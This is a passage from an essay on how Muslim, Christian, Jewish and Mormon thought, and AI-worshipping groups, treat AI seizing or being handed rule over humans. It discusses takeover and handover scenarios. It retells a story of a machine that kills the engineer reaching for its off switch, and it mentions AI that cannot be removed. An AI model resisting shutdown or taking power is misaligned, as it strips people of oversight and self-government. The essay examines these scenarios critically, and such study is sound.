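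Ismaili Muslims would feel the loss of government differently, because they read the khalifa in Qur'an 2:30 as the living Imam, and Ismaili Gnosis explains that the earth is never without one. The Imam would still be khalifa even if an AI took over every government on earth.

### Peoples whom God can replace

The Qur'an repeatedly warns its hearers that God can do without them. According to 6:133, he could take them away and replace them with whatever he wills, just as he raised them from the offspring of other people. Verse 47:38 tells people reluctant to spend in God's cause that if they turn away, he will put another people in their place, "and they will not be like you". According to 10:14, God made the hearers successors to earlier generations to see how they would behave.

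Most commentators assume the replacements would be human. A modern commentary on 6:133, in QuranEnc's *Translation of the Meanings of the Noble Qur'an*, says God would bring others who believed in him and obeyed him. According to one hadith, a report of Muhammad's words or deeds, his companions asked him who the replacements in 47:38 would be. He clapped Salman, a Persian, on the leg and said they would be this man and his people.

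Some classical commentators considered the possibility that the replacements would not be human. The Arabic of 6:133 has "what he wills", not "whom he wills". Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, writing around 1200, reports that commentators disagreed about what this meant. Some expected creatures like humans and jinn but more obedient, while Abu Muslim al-Isfahani thought God meant that he could make a third kind, unlike either. Al-Zamakhshari allowed for non-human replacements in a similar verse, 4:133, where God could "bring others". The grammarian Abu Hayyan objected that in Arabic "others" must be of the same kind as what came before, just as "she sold a horse and bought another" in English means that she bought another horse.

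So the tradition allows for a non-human successor, but these commentators were discussing what God could create and did not have a manufactured successor in mind. Applying the verses to AI is therefore an inference. It does not necessarily fail because humans would build the AI, whereas God does the replacing in the verses, since many Muslim theologians hold that God creates human actions too. They cite 37:96, where Abraham tells people who carve idols that God created both them and what they make.

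A better objection is that the replacements are supposed to obey God where their predecessors didn't. A program that can't disobey him would be no better a replacement than the mountains, which have never disobeyed him. The verses are also threats, and people make threats hoping not to carry them out. A believer who welcomed AI as the promised replacement would be accepting the threatened outcome instead of trying to avoid it.

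### Çelik on what superintelligence would leave

In *Answering Divine Love*, Çelik (2023) returns to the angels' question of what makes humans so special, this time with a superintelligent AI in mind. He says pre-modern Sunni commentators gave two answers, stewardship and what he calls "reproductive knowledge", presumably so called because Adam repeats what God taught him. These answers distinguished humans from angels, who didn't know the names and hadn't been put in charge of the earth. Çelik considers both answers "brittle". A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence and power, so humans could no longer claim to know the most or manage the earth best.

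His worry applies to recent Muslim writing as well as to old commentaries. According to Berriah, Lazhar treats the human ability to know things, name them and act on them as God's evidence that humans are fit for the office. A chatbot can already name more things than any one person, and in more languages. *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, in the journal of Turkey's state religious authority, attributes human superiority over most creatures to intelligence and will. It cites Qur'an 17:70, in which God honours humans, carries them over land and sea, gives them good things and sets them above many creatures, though not all. The verse does not mention intelligence or will.

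Çelik bases a new account of human distinctiveness on Ibn al-Arabi, the Andalusian mystic who died in 1240. Ibn al-Arabi relied on a saying in which God explains that he was a hidden treasure and loved to be known, so he created the world. Most hadith scholars consider the saying inauthentic, but Ibn al-Arabi accepted it on the strength of mystical insight. On this view, humans matter because of how fully they can respond to God's love of being recognised. They respond partly by imitating divine virtues that work in "counterintuitive and illogical ways", as a shopkeeper does when he forgives the assistant who robbed him and gives him back the keys. They also respond by showing "fragility and lack", and so know from experience what it is to need a God who needs nothing.

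This resembles Dorobantu's appeal to love and vulnerability, but Çelik is more generous to machines. He thinks a superintelligence would already partly respond to God's love, but would have to progress in both respects before it could respond as humans do.

The two parts fit together awkwardly. God forgives without being fragile, so a human who sacrifices a great deal to forgive is in that respect unlike God. Çelik could answer that people reflect God both by resembling him in mercy and by contrasting with him in their need, which is close to Ibn al-Arabi's own view. But an AI also has needs, such as electricity, cooling water and the goodwill of its owners, and in Islamic theology every created thing depends on God. Çelik presumably means that a creature must recognise its need, not merely have it. He does not rule out that an AI might come to do that too, so his new mark of human distinctiveness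 may also fail, though later than the old ones.

His answer, like Dorobantu's, does nothing to keep humans in government. In the handover case, people might feel their dependence on God more because they would have much less power of their own. Displacement could be good for them by that standard, which suggests that a Muslim needs other standards too.

Çelik may also have given up on human stewardship too soon. Idris and Lazhar both treat stewardship as a responsibility given by God, not just a skill, so a more skilful machine would not by itself end the human claim to it.

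### The calf and the heart

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, is less concerned with what AI can do than with how people treat it. His essay *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, retells two episodes from the life of Moses. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers help keep him in power by making ropes and staffs look alive. Chaudhary compares AI researchers to these sorcerers. In the second, while Moses is away, al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold into a calf that lows, and they worship it. Chaudhary thinks AI companies are likewise melting down humanity's art and writing to make their models.

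In the Qur'an, however, the complaint about the calf is that it couldn't answer the people, or do them harm or good (20:89). A chatbot can do all three, so Chaudhary has to argue that its answers are hollow. He does, but hollowness is harder to show in something that answers than in a calf that can't. He also leaves out how the sorcerers' story ends. They are the first to see that Moses's staff is no trick, and they defy Pharaoh even though he threatens to crucify them, so comparing AI researchers to them is partly flattering.

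Chaudhary concludes that, in practice, people must keep the option to refuse AI, individually and collectively, "without any disadvantage to those who refuse". That condition rules out the handover case regardless of the argument about idols, because nobody in it can still refuse. The requirement that refusal bring no disadvantage is harder to meet. A government can keep a human clerk at the tax office for people who want one, but it would struggle to protect a farmer who refuses AI from a neighbour who uses it to grow wheat at half the cost.

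In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, the theologian Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour (2025) argues that AI may imitate the intellect but can't truly understand anything because it has no *qalb*, the heart, which in the Qur'an is an organ of understanding as well as feeling. He complains that Muslims have concentrated on how AI challenges the mind. He calls humans stewards, citing Qur'an 2:30 and 6:165, and wants them to develop AI for medicine and education while closing off uses that lead to harm.

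Qur'an 7:179, one of Abdelnour's proof texts, poses a problem for him because it describes people who "have hearts with which they do not understand". Having a heart therefore doesn't make anyone wise, rulers included. His discussion of prayer may be more useful here than his theory of knowledge. He says an AI can't lead the daily prayers, however perfectly it recites, because a prayer leader needs intention and reverence. *Imam* means both prayer leader and ruler, and early Muslims reportedly accepted Abu Bakr as caliph partly because Muhammad had chosen him to lead the prayers. One could infer that whatever is unfit to lead prayer is unfit to govern. Abdelnour doesn't draw this inference, and it has a weakness, since an excellent prayer leader may be unable to manage a budget.

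### A trust the machine never accepted

In 33:72 God offers the *amana*, or trust, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it out of fear. The human being accepts it, and the verse calls him "unjust and ignorant". Scholars have understood the trust as religious duty, as reason and free choice, or as the whole of human responsibility on earth. Setting out Idris's case, Islam.wiki lists four differences between a trust and sovereignty: the holder receives the trust but doesn't own it, the giver sets the terms, the holder must account for it, and the giver can take it back.

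The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman built an ethics on this verse. Amaliah's *Muslims and the Machine* (2026) describes how Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli, Hamzi and Khan applied it to AI in 2025. They argue that ethics can't rest on law alone, and they derive three responsibilities from the trust, towards God, towards knowledge and towards creation. The article applies the second to chatbots that invent sayings of Muhammad, and the third to the water that data centres use. It also says that people can't outsource their accountability before God to an algorithm. Its hardest example is Lavender, a system that, according to Human Rights Watch, scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. An officer who approves a name from such a list will have to answer for the death, even if he spent only a few seconds on it. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) says more generally that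 Islamic ethics places moral responsibility on humans as vicegerents, and concedes that AI challenges this principle.

Nobody in these accounts could lose the trust to a machine just because the machine had taken over their work. In the verse, only God offers the trust, and no machine has received that offer. Being lifeless would not by itself disqualify a machine, since God also offered the trust to the mountains.

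Islamic law's rules for an ordinary amana, property left in someone's care, help to test this. Suppose a traveller leaves a purse with a neighbour and a thief takes it. The neighbour owes nothing if he looked after it properly, but he must pay if he left the door open. In either case, the thief has the purse but isn't its keeper. An AI that seized control would be like the thief. The humans who had tried to prevent it would not be answerable for the loss, but those who had built it carelessly would be.

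A believer might still wonder whether God had sent whoever seized power. When the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258 and killed the caliph, many Muslims saw it as God's punishment. About forty years later, Ibn Taymiyya nevertheless ruled that Muslims should fight the Mongols, who had by then converted to Islam. His ruling implied that conquerors didn't gain the right to rule just because God had allowed their conquest and their leaders prayed.

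In the handover case, the neighbour gives the purse to a clever cousin. Jurists generally hold the neighbour liable if he gives it to an outsider without the owner's permission and it is lost. Even if the cousin invests the money brilliantly, the neighbour had no right to hand it over. A defender of AI government could reply that God permits delegation, since in Qur'an 4:58 he tells people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them. Ibn Taymiyya based a book about government on that verse and argued that rulers must appoint the fittest person to every post, judged by strength and trustworthiness. A superhuman AI would certainly be strong, but Ibn Taymiyya traced trustworthiness to the fear of God, and an AI that behaved perfectly because of its training would not have that fear.

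Even if the cousin is fit and honest, the neighbour must be able to return the purse when the traveller comes home and asks for it. If humans hand rule to an AI and can't take it back, they can't return what was entrusted to them. An irreversible handover is therefore a fault in itself, however well the AI governs.

Muslim scholars have so far tried to avoid this in their own field by keeping final authority for themselves. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests language models on 1,200 years of Islamic law, reports that religious authorities in several countries reserve independent legal reasoning for qualified human scholars. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants such scholars to vet all AI output on religious matters. That will work as long as some scholars have learned the law without AI and can therefore tell when it is wrong.

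## Religious movements that welcome rule by AI

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car programme, thought people should worship an AI. In 2015 he registered a church in California called Way of the Future, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out that "realization" could mean finding a Godhead that already exists or building one. Levandowski evidently meant building one, since he told Wired in 2017 that "what is going to be created will effectively be a god".

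Artists and chatbot users have since formed groups with similar hopes. Few of these groups say plainly that AI should govern, and their size and sincerity are often hard to judge.

### Way of the Future

The statement of beliefs of Levandowski's church, quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, promised a "peaceful and respectful transition" in who is in charge of the planet, "from people to people + 'machines'". Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* cuts the quotation short and finishes the sentence in its own words with "from people, to machines", which turns shared rule into a complete handover. Levandowski invited the harsher reading by hinting that people might end up as pets or livestock depending on how they behaved before the transition.

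The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* found little evidence of an actual church behind the headlines about Levandowski's church. It reported no activities, assets, income or expenses to the tax authorities between 2015 and 2017. In February 2017 Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, and accused him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him if he didn't cooperate, and the next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died. The timing looks suspicious, but he had registered the church two years earlier, so he can't have invented it to deal with the lawsuit.

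The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to official records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and gave its $175,172 to a civil rights legal fund. In November 2023, Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving it with "a couple thousand people", a figure that Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated from another website. The only gathering The Revealer could find was a Reddit group with 342 members, and the magazine couldn't establish whether Levandowski was involved. The group's moderator declined an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" did not mean a press team.

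Way of the Future has legal paperwork, money and a statement of beliefs, but it may not have a congregation. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* calls it the first AI-based church registered under American law, but registration doesn't prove that anyone belongs to it.

### Theta Noir and the chatbot faiths

Theta Noir, a collective of ten artists founded in 2020, awaits an AI called MENA. Its *operating manual for the Birth of MENA* describes a "self-coding super intelligence" that will "guide us through the darkness", and provides gestures, chants and rituals for contacting it. The collective also sold memberships and digital art. When Motherboard asked the founder, Mika Johnson, whether Theta Noir was a cult, he answered, "That's really hard for me to comment on" (quoted in Ingram).

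The online encyclopaedia entry *Theta Noir* says that the project began as an album and had become an alternative reality game by 2023, with coded messages for players to solve. The same entry says members expect MENA to be a "benevolent, omnipotent overlord", but that is the encyclopaedia's wording, and the group itself prefers to speak of guidance and symbiosis. *Symbiote*, Theta Noir's official publication, says that it exists to share "our beliefs and practices", which sounds sincere, though the same statement could also be part of a well-made game. Coyne (2026), in *AI nature cult*, finds the group unusual for picturing AI as the connective tissue of a planetary organism, a picture in which nobody rules.

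The groups that formed around chatbots in 2025 had no founder. Adele Lopez, a software engineer tracking people's delusions about AI, noticed that chatbots were giving different users the same symbols and talk of spirals. The users then found one another on Reddit and Discord, according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, and Lopez named the belief spiralism. One of them told Rolling Stone that he was witnessing "the emergence of sovereign beings" (Ryan, 2025, in *CultNEWS101 Articles*). He seems to have meant that the chatbots govern themselves, which doesn't require them to rule anyone else. The movement may already be shrinking, since about half the users Lopez followed had gone quiet, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*.

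A related group, the Church of Robotheism, teaches that God can speak through any material, and its followers believe they have woken a dormant God inside a chatbot. According to The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, the chatbots call them "spark bearers". This title flatters followers more than it places them under anyone's rule.

In January 2026 AI agents appeared to start a religion of their own on Moltbook, a social network where only agents are supposed to post. They called it Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt, and wrote prophecies and hymns. According to HackerNoon's *Algorithmic Ventriloquism*, the story began when a man announced on X that his agent had built a religion overnight. Renstrom (2026) explains that humans have to register the agents and can tell them what to post about, and Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, adds that some of the agents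 appeared to be people posing as agents. The religion's name is a pun on Rastafarianism and its symbol is a crab, so it is probably a joke that someone's software continued, and poor evidence that machines want worshippers.

Deference to AI may matter more outside these groups than in them. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. He compares AI to a charismatic leader who needs neither a church nor disciples. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live underground and a machine supplies everything they need. They boast of having no religion, but they treat the machine's instruction manual as a holy book. The committee that runs the machine eventually makes reverence official because the public demands it. Forster's characters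 worship the machine because they already depend on it, so a country could reach the end of the handover case before anyone there began to worship AI.

### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, welcomes AI as humanity's successor without any talk of gods. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or could decide the matter for everyone. He also argued that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over, and that people can choose to see these successors as offspring and be proud of them.

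Sutton's last premise is that the intelligent will get power, which doesn't show that they ought to have it. His pride in the outcome doesn't show this either, since a father can be proud of a son who does wrong. The premise is also doubtful as a generalisation about people, since physicists are on average cleverer than senators but have less power.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, comes closer to claiming that an AI could have a right to rule. He wants humanity to build what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it control government and decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing powers that humans can't imagine. Most AI systems would fail this test, and Faggella thinks the present race between companies is likely to produce an unworthy successor. He therefore favours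 international limits on the race, which puts him close to Leo XIV on near-term policy.

### What makes a welcome religious

Submission alone doesn't make a view religious, because people also submit to threats. An example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong about a future AI that tortures everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, counts it as a bigger belief community than Way of the Future. But the basilisk would get obedience through blackmail, and people can give in to blackmail without thinking the blackmailer deserves their obedience.

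Worship is a better sign, but it needn't have anything to do with rule. A spiralist can revere a chatbot that controls nothing, not even its own subscription price. And a claim about rightful authority can be entirely secular, as Faggella's is. (The broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Sam Altman that AI was "obviously a religion" because it gives more certain answers than any person can, according to University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?*. By that standard a pocket calculator is at least a sect.)

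For Jews, Christians and Muslims, accepting rule by an AI becomes idolatry when people stop holding the AI to any standard above itself. In the dominion order, every ruler except God answers to someone. Faggella requires that an AI successor be worthy and has written down what would count as worthy, so he keeps a standard by which he could reject it. Someone who thought that whatever the AI decided was right because the AI decided it would have put the AI in God's place, even without any ritual of worship.

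### From intelligence to obedience

These views share an argument, though hardly anyone states all of it:

1. The most intelligent being has the right to rule.
2. AI will be more intelligent than any human.
3. So humans ought to submit to AI.

Levandowski justifies calling a superhuman AI a god by asking what else one would call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". He described the objects of his revived religion to Bloomberg as things that see everything, know everything, "and maybe help us". He thus presents their knowledge as certain but their goodness as only possible, although their goodness is what one would most want to establish before submitting to them.

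The first premise fails in ordinary life. A patient may know that her surgeon understands the operation far better than she does, but the surgeon still needs her consent. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that being right about what people should do puts someone in charge of them. This objection doesn't depend on believing that God appoints rulers.

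A more careful advocate of rule by AI could borrow from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He thought an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by judging for themselves. A superhuman AI could easily pass this test for drug doses and flood defences. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. But this exception may cover little of government, because each item in a national budget looks like a question with better and worse answers, and an AI given the right to settle each item would eventually control the whole budget. An opponent would have to argue that governing a country is also a matter where people's deciding for themselves is more important than deciding correctly.

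In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick answers people who think AI already has divine standing. A founder of AGI House, where AI developers live together, had told the New York Times that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick turns to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject the choice because they think God and goodness can't be separated. Nobody has a reason to say that about AI, which could easily choose something bad. Kaebnick concludes that people should pursue the good, and regulate AI to achieve it, whether or not AI is God.

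Kaebnick's argument defeats the view that AI's choices would be good by definition. It has less effect on someone who says that AI will know what is good better than people do, since that person agrees with Kaebnick about the standard and doubts only that humans can apply it. But then people need some evidence of the AI's goodness apart from its own word. Abraham asks God for such evidence in Genesis 18. When he hears what God intends for Sodom, he asks whether the judge of all the earth will not do what is just, and bargains until God agrees to spare the city for the sake of ten righteous people. Citizens can likewise ask whether an AI will act justly.

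Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, retells Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets and only then ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. One engineer leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The engineers learn that nobody can turn the machine off, but not whether it is good.

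Leo XIV discusses the wish to surpass the human in paragraphs 115 to 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His discussion applies most directly to Sutton, who treats humanity as one stage in a longer development, and less to Way of the Future, whose formula still includes people. Theta Noir falls somewhere between them because, according to Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, MENA will bring humans "the great upgrade". Leo barely addresses humans handing over rule to AI in these paragraphs or in paragraph 126.

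### Delio and the Mormon transhumanists

Some religious thinkers are enthusiastic about advanced AI but don't want it to rule. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University who first trained as a scientist, argued in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) that AI is part of the evolution of nature. She follows Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that the universe was growing more complex and more conscious, and that human minds were joining into a layer of thought around the earth. Delio thinks computers continue that process. She criticises the kind of transhumanism that offers individuals longer lives and better brains, and hopes for a humanity more deeply connected through its machines. She thinks religion is needed to guide AI in that direction.

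Theta Noir admires Teilhard too. In MOW's *E se Dio fosse una super intelligenza artificiale?* the collective says that his work predicts MENA, and on that basis it claims a link with Catholic tradition. Teilhard would have objected that the goal of evolution, the Omega Point, is God, who draws the world towards himself, and that nobody can build it. He also held that true union makes people more distinctly themselves, so a superorganism that dissolved them would not be the union he described.

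Delio's account leaves open whether people would have any say in the systems they are connected to. A junior clerk can be on a large company's mailing list and have no say in how the company is run. Delio might reply that rule is the wrong thing to want and that relationships of mutual dependence should replace it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to stop depending on people, in which case the relationship would not be mutual.

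The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, has a different reason not to want an AI ruler. Latter-day Saints believe that humans can become like God, and the association thinks God intends science and technology to help them do so. On this view, people should respond to a superhuman mind by reaching its level themselves. Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. When Epstein compared him to Ray Kurzweil, he replied that "Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist… yet", whereas Cannon believes that God already exists.

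Mormon scripture contains something close to the first premise of the argument for submission. In the Book of Abraham (3:19), God says that wherever one spirit is more intelligent than another, there will be a third more intelligent still, and that he is more intelligent than all of them. A few verses later he chooses the "noble and great ones" to be his rulers, but he chooses them because they are good. *Doctrine and Covenants* 121 also warns that almost everyone who gets a little authority begins to exercise "unrighteous dominion", and it allows priesthood holders to keep their influence only by persuasion, patience and love. An AI could be very persuasive, which is one reason to require patience and love of it as well.

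Cannon's hope also depends on timing and access. If AI becomes superhuman decades before people do, it or its owners will rule them for those decades. If only some people can afford to become superhuman, they will rule the rest.

### Romans 13 under an AI government

Paul tells the Christians in Rome to be subject to the governing authorities, because "there is no authority except from God" (Romans 13:1). He wrote this in the late 50s, when Nero was emperor, so he can't have meant only godly rulers. Suppose a Christian lives two generations into the handover case. The AI collects her taxes and runs the courts. It punishes theft and rewards honesty, as Paul expects a ruler to do. Could she accept it as God's appointed ruler?

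Paul calls the ruler God's servant, and a servant of this sort needn't know whom it serves. In Isaiah 45, God anoints the Persian king Cyrus and tells him twice that he does not know the God who has chosen him. This offers a reply to the objection that a machine without faith or conscience can't serve God. The equivalent Muslim teaching is harder to extend to AI, because Qur'an 4:59 tells believers to obey those in authority "among you", and an AI is not obviously a member of any community.

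She could therefore pay her taxes with a good conscience, but she couldn't worship the AI. In Daniel 3, three Jewish officials who help administer Babylon for Nebuchadnezzar choose to be thrown into a furnace rather than bow to his statue. So a believer can obey a ruler in civil matters and still refuse everything that Levandowski's church was for, or that the speaking image in Revelation demands.

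Her grandparents could not have used Romans 13 to justify handing over power either. Paul tells people to obey the government they already live under, and while humans governed, that meant obeying humans. If a parliament had banned superhuman AI, Levandowski would have had to respect the ban under Paul's instruction. God also complains in Hosea 8:4 that Israel "made kings, but not through me", so people can apparently set up a ruler without his approval. A later subject's duty to obey that ruler does not show that God approved of the ruler's appointment.

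Romans 13 would be just as useful to whoever overthrew the AI, once the new government was established. Paul doesn't say how long that takes, so after a seizure of power believers would have to decide when the conqueror had become an authority. Many German Protestants quoted Romans 13 in support of Hitler. In the Barmen Declaration of 1934, their opponents accepted that God appoints the state to provide justice and peace, but denied that it could become "the single and totalitarian order of human life". An AI that ran the budget, the courts, the schools and the army, and also wrote the sermons, would fit that description.

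A believer could consistently accept rule by AI while expecting humans to govern again, much as the Jewish exiles lived in Babylon. Jeremiah told them to pray for the city and seek its welfare, and they still expected to go home. The believer could obey the AI's laws, pray for whoever maintained it, and teach her children skills they would need to govern, such as drawing up a budget.

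## What theology adds to secular arguments about loss of control

A believer living under an AI government might teach her children to draw up a budget because she expects God to return humans to office. An unbeliever might do the same because she thinks people should run their own affairs, or doubts that the AI's good behaviour will last. It is harder to find a case in which only the believer has a reason to object to AI rule.

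In Russell's gorilla problem, humans lose power over their own future and perhaps their lives. A believer would think that humans have also stopped doing a job God gave them, so the loss concerns God as well.

Theological and secular arguments would also assign blame differently. Kulveit and colleagues explain disempowerment by competition and incentives, and their account works even if nobody has behaved badly. A charge of usurpation or abdication needs a culprit. Under the 2019 Evangelical Statement, as quoted by Christianity Today, there is always one, because the Statement denies that humans "can or should cede" their moral responsibilities to AI.

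AI rule that left people well off would satisfy anyone who cares only about welfare, but not an unbeliever who values self-government. It would be wrong on most of the religious readings too. The unbeliever also has to consider that displacement might be permanent, since extinction can't be reversed and a well-defended AI may be impossible to remove. Christians expect God to give dominion back in the end, as he does in Daniel 7, but they don't know how long they would have to wait.

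The religious readings also differ from one another, depending on how humans lose their rule:

| Reading | Seizure case | Handover case |
|---|---|---|
| Usurpation | Fits whoever sent the AI, and fits the AI itself only if something without a will can usurp | Fits badly, because people give their decisions away |
| Abdication | Fits only those who could have prevented the seizure and didn't | Fits those who gave up decisions they had a duty to keep, but not their grandchildren |
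| Babel | Explains why people built the AI, but little of what it does next | Fits if one system runs everything, less well if every town chose freely |
| The Fall | Something meant to be subject to humans resists them | People follow a creature's advice until they can't go back |
| Technique | Fits badly, because technique has no ruler | Fits closely, because each step adopts a better method |
| The powers | Fits if the AI serves an institution or spirit that already dominates people | Fits officials who keep their titles and lose their power |
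| The Islamic trust | The AI holds power without holding the trust, like a thief with a purse | People have given away something they must be able to return |
| Secular loss of control | Fits fully | Fits, but counts as a harm only if self-government matters apart from welfare |

### Good government and kind masters

Objecting to an AI that seizes the army doesn't require theology. Theology has more to contribute in the handover case, where it can provide grounds for calling displacement wrong even though the AI governs well, but secular philosophers have reached the same verdict. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. People in the handover case are in that position even if the AI never turns cruel. Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even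 if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, so the objection also applies to later generations.

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people can't sell themselves into slavery because their lives belong to God, who made them. The liberal idea that people can't sign away certain freedoms therefore has partly theological origins. John Stuart Mill later defended it without appealing to God in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the freedom to choose doesn't include the freedom to give up choosing.

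To see what theology adds, suppose that people can take back the decisions they have handed to an AI. Every ten years, a country holds a referendum on dismissing its AI. The AI trains several thousand officials who could replace it, and it would leave if it lost. After an honest debate, 95 per cent of voters keep it because they would rather raise their children and play music than sit on committees. Pettit's objection to domination is much weaker here, since voters can dismiss the AI. Rousseau argued that parents cannot give away their children's freedom, but these children can vote when they grow up.

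A believer who reads Genesis 1:28 as a command still thinks these voters are neglecting their duty, because God gave them the job and they aren't free to decline it. An Aristotelian, who thinks taking part in government belongs to a full human life, would also disapprove, but because the voters are missing something good, not because they are disobeying someone. The charge of disobedience is a real but narrow addition to the secular arguments, and it disappears if the verse is only a blessing. Many unbelievers would count it against theology, since it means faulting contented people who can change their minds.

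### Control that has to answer to someone

If researchers prevent loss of control and the resulting AI does exactly what its five owners tell it, those owners will rule everyone else.

Leo XIV raises this problem in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he worries that a few people decide the values AI must conform to. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in...* (2026) reports that Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies told an interfaith meeting in Athens the day after the encyclical's release that AI's power was "concentrated in the hands of a few". Secular writers share this worry, and democrats have long held that rulers must answer to the people they rule.

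The religious argument goes further than the secular one when people agree on something bad. If an entire country told its obedient AI to clear the last rainforest for cheap beef, humans would be in full control, with public consent. A believer would say they still had to answer to God for the animals. A secular ethicist could also condemn the order on the animals' behalf, so the conclusion isn't exclusively religious. But a believer is less likely to treat human control as the goal, because in Genesis humans always ruled under God's instructions.

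This is hard to turn into something a developer can test. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, tried in a speech on 17 October 2026, when he called for a "Humanity's First Exam" to measure whether an AI is trustworthy and has a moral compass, according to Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026). The name is a response to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Gong warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might get better at reasoning while their moral grounding stayed incomplete. He cited the Hugging Face attack and wanted limits on AI that shows "a will to power".

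An AI could pass such an exam and still behave badly, and someone has to write the exam. Gong works with a consortium of researchers at six universities with religious ties, including Notre Dame, Brigham Young and Yeshiva. The consortium is broader than one company's staff, but it is still a small group deciding what counts as good. Its first studies looked for religious bias in AI models, which does not show whether an AI would give power back.

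### Sloth and the serpent

The theologian Harvey Cox argued in *On Not Leaving It to the Snake* (1967) that Eve had already gone wrong when she took direction from an animal. He thought Christians had talked too much about pride and too little about sloth, by which he meant declining the responsibility of being human.

In the older tradition, sloth could look like hard work. John Cassian, writing for monks in the fifth century, describes a brother who can't bear to stay in his cell and convinces himself that he urgently needs to visit the sick. Cassian would have recognized the same sloth in a government minister who clears 400 emails and then signs the budget without reading it.

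Sloth explains some cases that competition doesn't. Kingsland's manager accepted ChatGPT's draft of a water ordinance even though the city wasn't racing its neighbours to produce one. If ease is enough to make people hand over decisions, an agreement to end the race between companies and states would slow the handover but not stop it.

Psychologists call part of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people made fewer such errors when they expected to have to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The result suggests that being answerable keeps people attentive, which is roughly what theologians would hope. But the participants expected to justify themselves to an experimenter very soon, and expecting a Last Judgment at an unknown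 date might have a weaker effect.

### Whether God would allow it

In 2009 the American congressman John Shimkus read God's promise to Noah aloud at a hearing on climate change and said that man would not destroy the earth. The promise covers only another flood, so it would not support a believer who said the same about AI.

Jesus promises to be with his disciples "to the end of the age" (Matthew 28:20), and Paul expects some believers to be alive when Christ returns (1 Thessalonians 4:17). If so, humanity can't die out before Christ returns. The Calvinist theologian R. C. Sproul argued more generally in *Chosen by God* (1986) that if even one molecule escaped God's control, nobody could rely on any of God's promises. On his view, AI couldn't defeat those promises, because God would control it too.

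But God could keep these promises while humans lost nearly everything. Christ could return to a few thousand believers in the mountains, or to billions of people living comfortably under an AI. In *Providence and Evil* (1977), the Catholic philosopher Peter Geach compares God to a chess grandmaster who wins whatever his opponents do, but a grandmaster may sacrifice pieces to win. The texts therefore give a believer some reason to rule out extinction before the end of the age, and a reason to think displacement won't outlast it, but no reason to expect humans to govern in the meantime.

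Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, rejected even the confidence that God would prevent human extinction. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he argued that Christians took responsibility away from the people who had the bombs when they said that nuclear war might be God's way of ending history, or that God would never let it destroy humanity. He also wanted theologians to stop picturing God as a king or father who intervenes. Most believers would reject that, but they don't have to accept it to share his doubt. In a rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes (7:13), God shows Adam the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it.

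Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's chief diplomat, has said of AI that humanity's future really is under threat, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ukraine's Channel 24. He may not have meant extinction, but he evidently doesn't think providence makes alarm inappropriate.

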